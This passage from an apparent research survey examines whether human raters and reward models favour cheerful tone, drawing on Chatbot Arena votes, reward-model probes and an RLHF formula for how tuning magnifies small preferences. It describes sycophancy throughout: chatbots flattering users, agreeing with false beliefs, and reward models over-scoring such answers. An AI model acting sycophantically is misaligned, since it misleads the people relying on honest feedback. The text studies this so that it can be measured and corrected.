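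The founder's vote may depend on whether they are asked which answer they like more or which is more accurate. Ayduk and colleagues, in *Consistency over flattery*, cite a meta-analysis of how people react to feedback about themselves. People's feelings about the feedback depended mostly on how flattering it was, while their judgements of its accuracy depended heavily on whether it fitted their view of themselves. A founder who secretly doubts the plan could enjoy the cheerful answer more and still judge the blunt one more accurate. A confident founder might choose the cheerful answer on both counts.

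Real votes provide some evidence, although it concerns agreement with the user rather than cheerfulness. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly answers validated users' claims. They then subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable answer from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The table gives this difference in percentage points for three datasets.

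| Dataset | Who voted | All claims | Valid claims about the user's own actions or work | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, voting as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +15.1 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +11.5 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +3.1 | –2.3 |

The gap was slightly smaller overall for real users, who have a stake in the answer, than for crowdworkers. It was also smaller for valid claims about the user's own work, but about seven times as large for invalid moral claims. These figures suggest that having a stake doesn't always make people favour agreement, but they can't isolate the effect of the rater's position because the datasets also contain different prompts, answers and instructions.

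*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The answer may seem more supportive, even to a rater who knows the belief is false, or the rater may share the belief and think the answer is correct. The second reason always applies to people who rate answers to their own prompts, because they hold whatever belief they expressed, but it applies to other raters only if they happen to share that belief. The paper therefore predicts that, if raters' preference for answers that match their own beliefs matters much, reward models and chatbots should become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts.

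Suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with a misconception 70% of the time if they share it and 45% of the time if they don't. Authors, who hold the misconception, would then choose that answer 70% of the time. Independent raters would choose it 52.5% of the time if three in ten shared the misconception (0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 45), and 67.5% of the time if nine in ten did. Hiring independent raters should therefore help most with unusual mistakes and very little with popular myths.

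No direct test of the conjecture seems to have been published. Shapira and colleagues tested existing reward models on ready-made pairs of agreeing and correcting answers, and did not vary who labelled the data. A direct test would record whether randomly chosen strangers share a prompt writer's belief, then have the writer and the strangers vote on the same pairs. If only the strangers who shared the belief voted like the writer, self-agreement would be the likely cause. If writers favoured agreeing answers more than even those strangers did, having a personal stake would probably matter as well.

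A positive result would still be only indirect evidence for a positive tilt, because the conjecture predicts that people will vote for positive answers only when they already think well of what they are asking about. Researchers would also need to include authors who are pessimistic about their own work, and check whether those authors still chose the more cheerful of two answers that agreed with them equally.

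## Measuring the preference for positive tone in human votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or says that they are tied or both bad. In April 2025 the site's operators used these votes to examine whether cheerful answers win more often, in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

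### How often each tone wins

The operators had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model assign each chatbot's tone one of five labels. They gave it the whole conversation and told it to judge only the chatbot's style, ignoring the user's messages and how pleasant the subject was. The labels were "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic or highly encouraging), "positive" (friendly and supportive), "neutral" (calm and factual), "negative" (slightly dismissive or mildly critical) and "very negative" (strongly dismissive, clearly critical, angry or sarcastic).

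The table shows how often an answer with the tone on the left beat an answer with the tone at the top.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

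Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But win rates didn't rise steadily with positivity. Very negative answers beat negative and neutral ones, and did slightly better against very positive answers than against positive ones. LMArena gives no vote counts or margins of error for these rates, so some of the irregularity may be due to chance.

On its current site, Arena suggests that very negative answers did well because of prompts like "Roast me" and "Make fun of me", where the user wants to be insulted. This is plausible, but Arena didn't separate such prompts from the rest in its analysis. Removing them and recalculating the table would be a simple test.

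If many answers labeled "very negative" resemble LMArena's example, another possible explanation is that voters were rewarding accuracy. In that example, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot correctly replies that this never happened, explains why it is impossible, and calls the question nonsense. Apart from that last remark, the answer is a plain correction.

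Some of the other examples are wrong. The negative one answers a riddle about a girl called Sally, who has three brothers with two sisters each. It complains about the wording and concludes that Sally has seven sisters, when she has one. The neutral one fails to give a sentence in which each word is one letter longer than the last. A voter could reject either answer because it is wrong, whatever its tone.

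The definitions also mix tone with substance. If a reply calmly tells the founder of the meal-kit company that the plan has two serious holes, Gemini might label it negative because it is critical. It could easily label a reply that mentions neither hole as positive.

### From win rates to coefficients

Cheerful answers can win 64% of votes against neutral ones even if voters ignore tone. For example, a newer model might beat an older one in 70% of votes because it is more accurate. Suppose the newer model is cheerful in 40% of its answers and the older one in 10%, and all their other answers are neutral. When a cheerful answer meets a neutral one, the cheerful answer comes from the newer model six times out of seven, so the cheerful answer wins 64% of the time.

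The site has changed in roughly this way. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared English conversations on the site from summer 2024 with others from April to July 2025. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from 12% to 18%, and the average length rose from 563 to 995 tokens (words or pieces of words). Voters also tended to prefer more recent models.

To allow for such differences, LMArena added features of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

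P(A beats B) = logistic(strength of model A – strength of model B + Σ coefficient × style difference)

The regression estimates each model's strength and each feature's coefficient at the same time. A positive coefficient for cheerful tone means that cheerful answers win more often than we would expect from the strength of the models that wrote them and the other features in the regression.

The coefficients depend on how the researchers scale the style differences. In *Does style matter?* (2024), which describes the earlier version of this method, LMSYS divides the difference between two lengths by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then "normalizes" the result. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used the same approach to rate chatbots trained by AI agents, explains that this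 means dividing by the standard deviation across all comparisons. A coefficient is therefore the change in the log-odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

LMArena doesn't explain how it turned the tone labels into numbers, so we can compare the sizes of its tone coefficients but can't safely convert them into win rates.

| Feature | With length and formatting controls | Without them |
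|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral tone | –0.0258 | –0.0463 |
| Negative tone | –0.0428 | –0.0516 |
| Very negative tone | –0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Number of emoji | –0.0039 | –0.0048 |

Positive tones still do better than neutral and negative ones after the controls, but their coefficients are small. The coefficient for a very positive tone is about the same as the one for the number of headings (0.0290), and the coefficient for length is about eight times as large. Emoji make almost no difference once the regression includes tone. Every answer has exactly one tone label, so the tone coefficients can only be interpreted relative to one another.

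The comparison with length may understate the importance of tone. If LMArena scaled the tone labels like the other features, each coefficient measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, which for a rare label is much less than a complete change of tone. For example, if only one of the two answers was very positive in a tenth of comparisons, a standard deviation would be about a third of a complete change. Switching an answer to a very positive tone would have about three times the effect shown by the coefficient in the table.

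Controlling for length and formatting reduces the coefficient for a very positive tone by about a third and the one for a neutral tone by nearly half. Both columns of coefficients account for the strengths of the models, but the raw win rates do not. This is probably another reason the raw rates look so much more dramatic, but the coefficients and win rates are in different units, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap this explains.

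### Too much control, or too little

Controlling for length and model strength can hide a real preference for positive tone. Encouragement makes answers longer, so a regression may attribute votes for warmth to length. Similarly, if one model were cheerful in every answer, the regression would have no neutral answers from that model for comparison, and could count the benefit of its cheerfulness as part of its strength.

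In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) show how much the estimated effect of bold text can depend on whether the analysis controls for which model wrote each answer. They analysed votes from Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Chatbot Arena. Without this control, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning. With it, the figure was 11.0%. Some of the difference may arise because better models also use more bold text, and some because bold text itself helps certain models win.

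The researchers also checked whether controlling for style improved the ranking of the models. They compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many ability tests. The correlation with the index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. The first drop could easily be due to chance. But if the controls had removed only a bias, we might expect the ranking to move closer to measured ability, and it didn't.

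LMArena may also have controlled for too little. Its regression accounts for quality only through the average strength of the model that wrote each answer, not through whether the answer is correct, complete or relevant. A model might, for example, be cheerful only when it has solved the problem. LMArena warns that positive tone and quality may be correlated.

Errors in labelling tone can make the measured preference too small or too large. Random errors make the positive and negative groups more alike, which hides part of any real preference. Errors that depend on quality, such as labelling clumsy answers negative, can make voters appear to prefer positive tone when they don't.

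### Other analyses of Arena votes

Caoui's study is a useful check because it uses a different method and its coefficients are easier to interpret. A separate language model labelled the answers positive, neutral or negative, and 84% were neutral. Each label entered the analysis as a yes or no, so a coefficient gives the change in log-odds for a complete change of tone. The estimates come from 85,257 comparisons in English and control for model, length, formatting and readability.

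In the simplest version, a positive tone adds 0.177 to the log-odds compared with a neutral one. If a positive and a neutral answer were otherwise the same, the positive one would get 54.4% of the votes that go to either. A negative tone makes almost no difference (–0.016).

When the analysis lets people's tastes depend on the prompt, the average benefit of a positive tone falls to 0.054, or 51.3% of the votes, and is only about twice its standard error. The effect of a negative tone is now −0.337, so a negative answer gets 41.7% of the votes against a neutral one. These percentages apply to a voter with average tastes.

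A likely reason is that chatbots tend to use a positive or negative tone where people welcome it. If most insults come in answers to people who asked for them, a simple average makes negativity look harmless. On an average prompt, where nobody asked for it, a negative answer gets fewer votes. This would fit Arena's explanation for the success of very negative answers, and suggests that people dislike negativity more than they like cheerfulness.

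Caoui found that the average effect of a positive tone ranged from about –0.10 to 0.18 across six topics, and was weak or slightly negative for coding prompts. The effect varied even more across users than across topics. If users' tastes follow a bell curve, as the analysis assumes, about 55% of users prefer a positive tone to a neutral one for an average prompt.

These estimates share some of LMArena's problems. The language model's instructions give "insightful question" as an example of positive language and "this is a terrible idea" as an example of negative language. The first praises the user and the second criticises an idea, so part of the effect could be a preference for flattery or agreement. Caoui also warns that length is partly a proxy for completeness and accuracy.

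Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, looked at a wider range of traits in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena. For every trait, an AI judge decided which of the two answers showed it more, and the researchers compared its choices with the votes. Their measure, strength, runs from –1 to 1:

strength = (2 × share of votes for the answer with more of the trait – 1) × share of pairs where the trait applies

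A strength of 0.10 could mean that the answers differed on the trait in half of the pairs, and that voters chose the answer with more of it in 60% of those pairs.

| Most favoured traits | Strength | Least favoured traits | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | More concise | –0.09 |
| More verbose | 0.16 | More avoidant tone | –0.07 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | Admits more limits or uncertainty | –0.05 |
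| More examples | 0.10 | Refuses to answer | –0.05 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 | Ends with a follow-up question | –0.03 |

Cheerfulness and friendliness are not among the five most favoured traits, but voters may still prefer them, since a trait outside both lists could have a strength of up to 0.10. Some of the listed traits could also be confused with tone. Refusals are often calm or dismissive, so a dislike of refusals and evasive answers could look like a dislike of neutral or negative tone. Confidence is easy to mistake for positivity, although a chatbot can also be confident that a plan will fail.

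### Who votes, and in which language

People choose whether to visit Chatbot Arena and vote. Caoui describes the visitors as researchers, engineers and technically minded early adopters, and 21% of the English comparisons concerned mathematics or coding. If a positive tone helps least with coding, ordinary users' average preference for it could be stronger than these votes suggest. The visitors may also differ from other people in ways that reweighting the topics wouldn't correct.

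Paid raters avoid some of this self-selection. Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each pair of answers. Both groups favoured longer answers, but the preference was weaker among experts (strengths of 0.30 and 0.32) than among non-experts (0.37). Experts might also have weaker preferences for tone, but that needs separate measurement.

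The French data contain 137,293 votes for one answer over another. Zilinskas and colleagues measured the answers' formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure, but not their tone. Their closest measure of warmth was emoji use. An answer with one standard deviation more emoji had 3.3% higher odds of winning, which would give it 50.8% of the votes against an otherwise equal answer. In an exploratory breakdown, the increase in odds was 11.5% for writing tasks and 0.9% for explanations. Answers can be warm without emoji, so this is weak evidence about whether French voters prefer a positive tone.

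Newer votes show that length remains a problem for any such measurement. In the first round of voting organised by Huang and colleagues in October 2026, at a conference and online, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. One chatbot's typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens after further training, and its rating rose sharply, even with length and formatting controlled. Its answers may have improved as they grew longer, or the controls may have missed part of the appeal of length. Votes on naturally occurring answers can't easily distinguish these explanations, whether for length or for tone.

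### Rewriting one answer in several tones

Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that separating presentation from quality requires an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting. An experiment could vary tone in the same way.

Researchers would first list the facts that every version of an answer must contain. For the meal-kit plan, these would include the month when the cash runs out and the unrealistic order rate. Writers would then turn the list into cheerful, neutral and blunt answers with the same length and formatting. Writing each version from the list would be better than rewriting a finished answer, because voters might reject a version that reads as edited.

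Fact-checkers who didn't know the purpose of the study would list the claims in each version, and the researchers would discard any set whose claims differed. The checkers would also need to compare severity, because "You may want to look at your cash flow" and "you will run out of cash in July" differ in substance as well as tone. Separate groups could also each read one version and estimate the company's chance of survival. If readers of the cheerful version gave higher estimates, the two versions would not have conveyed the same information.

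Making a reply more cheerful may also make it seem less expert or more confident. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reports that instructing a chatbot to be concise made it seem significantly less expert, and that attempts to restore the lost trait often weakened the intended one. Readers should therefore rate each version for warmth, expertise and confidence before the voting starts, so that the writers can revise versions that differ in more than warmth.

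Voters would then see two versions in random order, without knowing that the study is about tone. Some voters should see two neutral versions, to show how often people prefer one wording over another for reasons unrelated to tone. The voters should include people who wrote the prompts and randomly chosen strangers, and the prompts should range from requests for encouragement to requests for criticism.

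The smaller the preference, the more votes the experiment needs. If the cheerful version gets 54.4% of the votes against the neutral one, as in Caoui's simplest estimate, about 1,000 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it gets 51.3%, the experiment would need nearly 11,000. These figures assume independent votes, so the researchers would need more if the same people voted repeatedly. They would also need enough votes for each type of prompt, because a preference for cheerfulness on some prompts and for bluntness on others could average out to an overall result near 50%.

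## Testing what reward models score highly

A reward model is easier to test than human voters because researchers can give it any answer and see the score. They can score thousands of answers to one prompt, or pairs of answers that no chatbot would produce on its own.

### Scoring every word as an answer

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the ten ranked in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The models were built on two families of language models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3. The researchers had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama, including emoji, parts of words and scraps of computer code.

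"Love" scored highest in eight of the models, "life" in one and "freedom" in one. The other high-scoring words varied more between models. One Gemma-based model gave high scores to "felicity", "wonder", "hope", "bliss" and "joy", while a Llama-based model from the same developer favored words such as "imagination", "opportunity", "loyalty" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suspect that these words appear mainly in unsafe answers that voters rejected. If so, a low score may reflect where a word appeared in the preference data rather than how unpleasant it is.

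The researchers repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", because a high score for "love" is no evidence of a positive tilt when the question asks for something great. They took each word's valence from established word lists, one of which runs from –5 to 5, and measured how steeply scores changed with valence, separately for positive and negative words.

| Question asks for | Words that score higher | Scores change more steeply among | Models with this difference in steepness |
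|---|---|---|---|
| The greatest thing ever | Positive | Positive words | 8 of 10 |
| The best thing ever | Positive | Positive words | 9 of 10 |
| The worst thing ever | Negative | Negative words, on average | 5 of 10 |

In the last row, negative words scored higher than positive ones when the question called for a negative word, so the scores mostly depended on whether a word fitted the question. If reward models simply added points for pleasantness, "joy" would outscore "misery" whatever the question was.

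A smaller liking for positive words could still exist alongside this. Suppose that each point of valence changes a word's score for two reasons, because the word fits the question better or worse (fit) and because pleasant words get extra points on any question (liking). Then:

change per point on "best" = liking + fit

change per point on "worst" = liking – fit

If the score rose by 0.5 per point on the "best" question and fell by 0.3 per point on the "worst" question, fit would account for 0.4 and liking for 0.1. Adding a word's two scores therefore cancels fit and leaves twice the liking.

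Christian and colleagues rank words by this sum to find answers that score well on both questions. The highest-ranked words are mostly evasive ones, such as "subjective", "depends", "impossible" and "disputed". But "love" is also in the top twenty for four of the ten models, including the three largest, and no word as unpleasant as "misery" is in the top twenty for any of them. This is weak evidence that the models score positive words highly in general, because if a model's scores are more spread out on "best" than on "worst", the sum will mostly reflect "best", and "love" will rank highly for that reason alone.

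The researchers also searched automatically for high-scoring answers longer than one token. The highest-scoring short answer to "greatest" was "LIFE" with some stray formatting, at 9.4, while the highest-scoring one to "worst" was "regret", at 4.6. Scores are comparable only between answers to the same prompt, so this gap doesn't show that the reward model penalizes unpleasant words.

Evasive answers are more informative because they compete with direct answers to the same question. When the search could use longer answers and started from a string of x's, it ended at a phrase about "authentic Love" for "best" and at "Never measurable, debated" for "worst". The reward model may have scored the evasion highly because a direct answer would have been unpleasant, or because voters had rewarded caution on questions where a blunt answer might offend somebody. In either case, the answer for "worst"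 was neutral, so it doesn't show that a cheerful answer would beat a blunt one.

To compare the scores with human judgements, the researchers used 1,805,124 votes from EloEverything, a website where people compare concepts, people and things that have Wikipedia pages. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the reward models and the voters was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the models and voters put about 64% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models ranked identity groups and sexual content lower than people did. This comparison could also test the claim more directly. If the things that reward models rank higher than people do are mostly pleasant, the models exaggerate a human preference for them.

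### What reward models inherit from language models

A reward model might score positive words highly for reasons unrelated to votes. One possible reason is familiarity, since common words appear far more often than rare ones in a language model's original training data. Christian and colleagues found that more frequent words scored significantly higher on "best" in all ten models, on "greatest" in eight and on "worst" in seven.

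Common words are also slightly more positive on average, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for valence. The frequency effect was then significant in only two models on "best" and five on "greatest", but in eight on "worst". This pattern would make sense if valence and frequency both affect scores. Common words score higher on "best" partly because they are pleasant, so controlling for valence reduces their advantage. On "worst", pleasantness lowers their scores, so the same control reveals more of the frequency effect. The researchers conclude that the frequency effect survives the control, but their results support this better for "worst" than for "best".

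Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, followed up the difference between "love" and "freedom". They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad, and two groups of words compiled by psychologists, one about relationships (such as "friends" and "family") and one about individual achievement (such as "success" and "skills"). On the positive questions, Gemma-based reward models ranked relationship words higher than Llama-based ones did, and Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. Gemma and Llama themselves differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, even in the base models, before any tuning.

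The researchers then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. The gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In their experiments, the two models came close together only with roughly 100,000 votes or more. In an extra test with models built on Qwen, another family of language models, a gap remained even after 100,000 votes.

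This experiment shows that a preference in a reward model needn't come from voters. Because most of the words in both groups are pleasant, it doesn't show that reward models inherit a general preference for pleasantness. To test for a positivity preference in the same way, researchers could train reward models from several base models on votes between answers that match in tone. If any of the finished models preferred cheerful answers, that preference would be hard to attribute to the votes.

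### Adding a feature to an otherwise similar answer

Whole answers are closer to what reward models score in practice, but comparisons between them are harder to control. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a language model to write pairs of answers in which one had much more of one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. For each feature, the study collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

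Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being the preferred answer was +0.36 for the reward models and –0.12 for people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice, so they were only a moderately good guide to what people prefer on these pairs. But some disagreement is unavoidable, because a majority of three people can easily change when the answers are nearly equal.

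The difference in sign between the two correlations is more informative than the difference in size, because counting which answer scores higher can make a slight but consistent preference look very strong. For example, if a reward model added 0.01 to the score of every answer with a list, the list would score higher every time the answers were otherwise equal, although 0.01 corresponds to only 50.2% of votes.

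The training data suggest how reward models could learn preferences that people don't have. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, voters chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other answer had none. But people liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed. A plausible explanation is that answers with jargon were often better in other ways, and the reward models learned to score jargon itself more highly as a result. The same might happen with warmth.

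To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. They then trained the models to score the preferred answer above the rewritten one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

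The correction made those two features worse because the reward models hadn't been overrating them. They had favored lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Before training a reward model to favor cheerful answers less, researchers would therefore need to check that it favors them more than people do.

Sycophancy is the closest of the five features to positive tone, which is not itself one of them. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!", followed by praise for an insightful question. This is both cheerful and flattering, and a reader could dislike it for either reason. People chose the sycophantic answers about half the time, while the three language models that the researchers tested as judges, including GPT-4o, chose them roughly 75–85% of the time. If a developer collects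 preferences from such judges, the data could favor this style even though no person expressed that preference.

### Exclamation marks, emoji and "Sure"

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested some surface signs of cheerfulness separately. For each feature, such as an exclamation mark or an opening like "Sure", they collected 200 chatbot answers that contained it and made a second version of each without it. The table shows how often seven preference models favoured the version with the feature, with ties counting as half a win.

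| Model | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, which writes its verdicts | 97.3% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| A Llama-based model that compares pairs | 70.5% | 64.3% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 55.0% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias, a reward model | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
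| Zephyr, scored through DPO | 26.5% | 72.0% | 21.0% |

The figures for the two models in the top rows are well above 50%, as we would expect if reward models generally favoured a cheerful manner. But all three reward models that score one answer at a time usually gave a lower score to the version with exclamation marks. Two of them also penalised emoji, and two penalised openings like "Sure". This makes it unlikely that every reward model has a positive tilt, but it doesn't rule one out, because these reward models are from 2024 and an answer can be warm without any of these markers.

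People's votes may lean slightly the other way, toward answers with exclamation marks. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, 18.5% of the preferred answers contained exclamation marks, compared with 15.8% of the rejected ones. But the preferred answers were also longer, and longer answers are more likely to contain an exclamation mark, so this is weak evidence that voters liked the punctuation itself.

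A reward model may learn to favour a surface feature from very few votes. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer with a list from a set of preference data, and a reward model trained on the rest favoured lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, and the new reward model favoured lists 77.5% of the time. Every added vote favoured the answer with a list. Real votes for a cheerful tone are much less consistent, so it might take many more of them to have a comparable effect.

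### Rewriting an answer and rewriting it back

To test whether reward models favor positive tone itself, researchers need pairs of whole answers that differ only in tone. A language model asked to rewrite an answer more cheerfully tends to correct spelling and tidy up sentences too. The reward model may then give the new version a higher score because it is better written.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that cancels these side effects. They ask a language model to rewrite an answer in the opposite tone, then to rewrite the result back to the original tone. They compare the two rewrites and ignore the original, so that both texts being compared have been through the rewriter.

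Suppose a reward model gives these scores to three versions of an answer about the meal-kit plan:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original blunt answer, with some clumsy sentences | 1.0 |
| Cheerful rewrite | 1.9 |
| Cheerful version rewritten to be blunt again | 1.5 |

The cheerful rewrite scores 0.9 higher than the original blunt answer, a gap that the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 71% of votes. But rewriting alone accounts for 0.5 of that gap, so the difference between the two rewrites is 0.4, or 60% of votes. Researchers should also test answers that start out cheerful, because removing cheerfulness can have a different effect from adding it.

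Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. They added typing errors only to the reviews that began with one. In one example, the original with errors scored –7.6, and both error-free rewrites scored –5.6. Comparing originals with single rewrites made an opening vowel seem to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more errors. Comparing the two rewrites showed almost no effect, as it should have.

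The method is guaranteed to give the right answer on average only if the rewriter's unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of tone. Corrected spelling fits the first condition well, but changed facts do not.

The researchers used the method to estimate the effect of positive sentiment on several leading reward models, using film reviews and chatbot answers. Their estimates were larger than the difference between the average scores of positive and negative texts. These estimates are the most direct evidence here that reward models favour positive text. However, a positive and a negative review of the same film differ in verdict as well as tone, and some of the rewritten chatbot answers differ in their facts.

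Ten examples that Reber and colleagues print from the chatbot data illustrate the problem. ArmoRM scored the positive rewrite higher than the negative one in eight, lower in one, and the same in one. The average gap was 0.020. The largest gap (0.070) came from an answer about what a criminal justice degree is "able" to provide, where the rewriter changed "able" to "unable". The next largest (0.052) came from an answer that recommended bouillabaisse as a wonderful seafood soup in one version and called it a disappointing one in the other. Without these two examples, the average gap is 0.010, and one of the remaining eight changes "popular" to "unpopular".

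Rewriting back doesn't cancel such changes. The answer about the degree was right at the start, wrong after the first rewrite and right again after the second, so the comparison was still between a right answer and a wrong one. Ten examples are too few to estimate how much of the overall effect came from errors like these, but they show that the sentiment result can't be taken as a measure of positive tilt in the strict sense.

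### A test for positive tilt

Researchers could adapt the method to measure positive tilt by adding the same checks on facts, severity and length as in an experiment with human voters. They should also tell the rewriter to change only warmth and enthusiasm, because "positive sentiment" is too loose an instruction. When Reber and colleagues asked for a negative version of a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrite described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

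As a control, the rewriter could paraphrase some answers twice without changing their tone. If those paraphrases differed in score as much as the cheerful and blunt versions did, the test would not have detected a tilt.

Varying what the user asks for would show whether a gap in scores reflects a general tilt toward cheerful responses. If the cheerful version scored 0.4 higher when the founder wanted encouragement and 0.4 lower when the founder wanted harsh criticism of the plan, the scores would reflect how well the tone fit the request. If the cheerful version scored higher in both cases, that would be much better evidence of a general tilt.

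Raw score gaps are hard to compare between reward models because their scales differ. In the one-word study, score variance was about 12 in one model and below 0.001 in another. For models trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, researchers can convert each gap into an expected share of votes. For other models, they can divide the gap by the spread of scores among ordinary answers to the same prompt.

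People should also vote on the same pairs. If they chose the cheerful version 52% of the time and the reward model's scores implied 60%, the reward model would have exaggerated their preference before tuning began. If the scores also implied 52%, the reward model would have learned the preference accurately, and any larger effect in the finished chatbot would have to arise later, for example from how strongly tuning favours responses with slightly higher rewards.

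## Calculating how far tuning enlarges a small preference

If a reward model scores positive answers slightly higher than neutral ones, the chatbot's shift towards positivity depends on how strongly it is tuned and on what the starting model already writes. Shapira and colleagues derive this relationship for an idealised form of RLHF, in which training reaches the best possible solution. They study sycophancy, but the mathematics applies to any trait of an answer, including tone.

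### From reward to probability

If we write tuning pressure for 1/β, what RLHF maximises is the average of each answer's reward minus its penalty, or net value:

net value = reward – (1 / pressure) × log(tuned probability / starting probability)

At the best solution, every answer has the same net value. If one answer had a higher value, training could improve the average by making that answer more likely, and its penalty would grow until the advantage was gone. Setting the net values equal and rearranging gives:

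tuned probability = starting probability × e^(pressure × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(pressure × reward) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Tuning therefore multiplies each answer's probability by a weight, and the weights average 1 over the starting model's answers. The tuned model's average level of a trait is the starting model's average of trait × weight. Subtracting the original level leaves a covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

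change in trait = covariance of the trait and e^(pressure × reward) / Z

Tuning increases a trait if the starting model's answers with more of that trait tend to have higher weights, and so higher rewards, and reduces it if they tend to have lower ones.

Shapira and colleagues use β for tuning pressure, as does *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Most work on RLHF, including *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), uses β for the penalty, which is the inverse of the pressure. A penalty of 0.1 is a pressure of 10, so confusing the two can make a huge predicted effect look negligible.

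### Traits that come along with quality

The covariance can be positive even if the reward model gives the trait no weight. If a model's cheerful answers are also its more accurate ones, rewarding accuracy will make it more cheerful. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) calls this hitchhiking. It shows that trait changes in training follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a trait's average in a population.

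In one experiment, a small language model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a hint from a user. The model was rewarded only for correct answers, whether or not it followed the hint. When the hints were right at least half of the time during training, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training. The covariance formula accounted for the changes to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means that changing the hint always changes the answer.

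This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in real training, although the formula here explains changes after they happen. Soubki and colleagues calculate the weights from the model's probabilities before and after each update, whereas Shapira and colleagues predict them from the rewards. Because of hitchhiking, a rise in cheerfulness after tuning doesn't by itself show that the reward model favors positivity.

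### Applying the formula to tone

The simplest case has only positive and neutral answers, with the same reward gap between any positive answer and any neutral one. Z cancels when we compare the two groups, leaving:

odds of a positive answer after tuning = odds before × e^(pressure × reward gap)

In LMArena's raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time, or odds of about 1.76 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap is the natural logarithm of those odds, which is 0.56.

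If the starting model is positive in 20% of its answers, the odds of a positive answer are 1 to 4, or 0.25. At pressure 1, tuning multiplies these odds by 1.76 to give 0.44, which is a share of about 31%. At pressure 5, it multiplies the original odds by 1.76 to the fifth power, or about 17, and the share rises to 81%.

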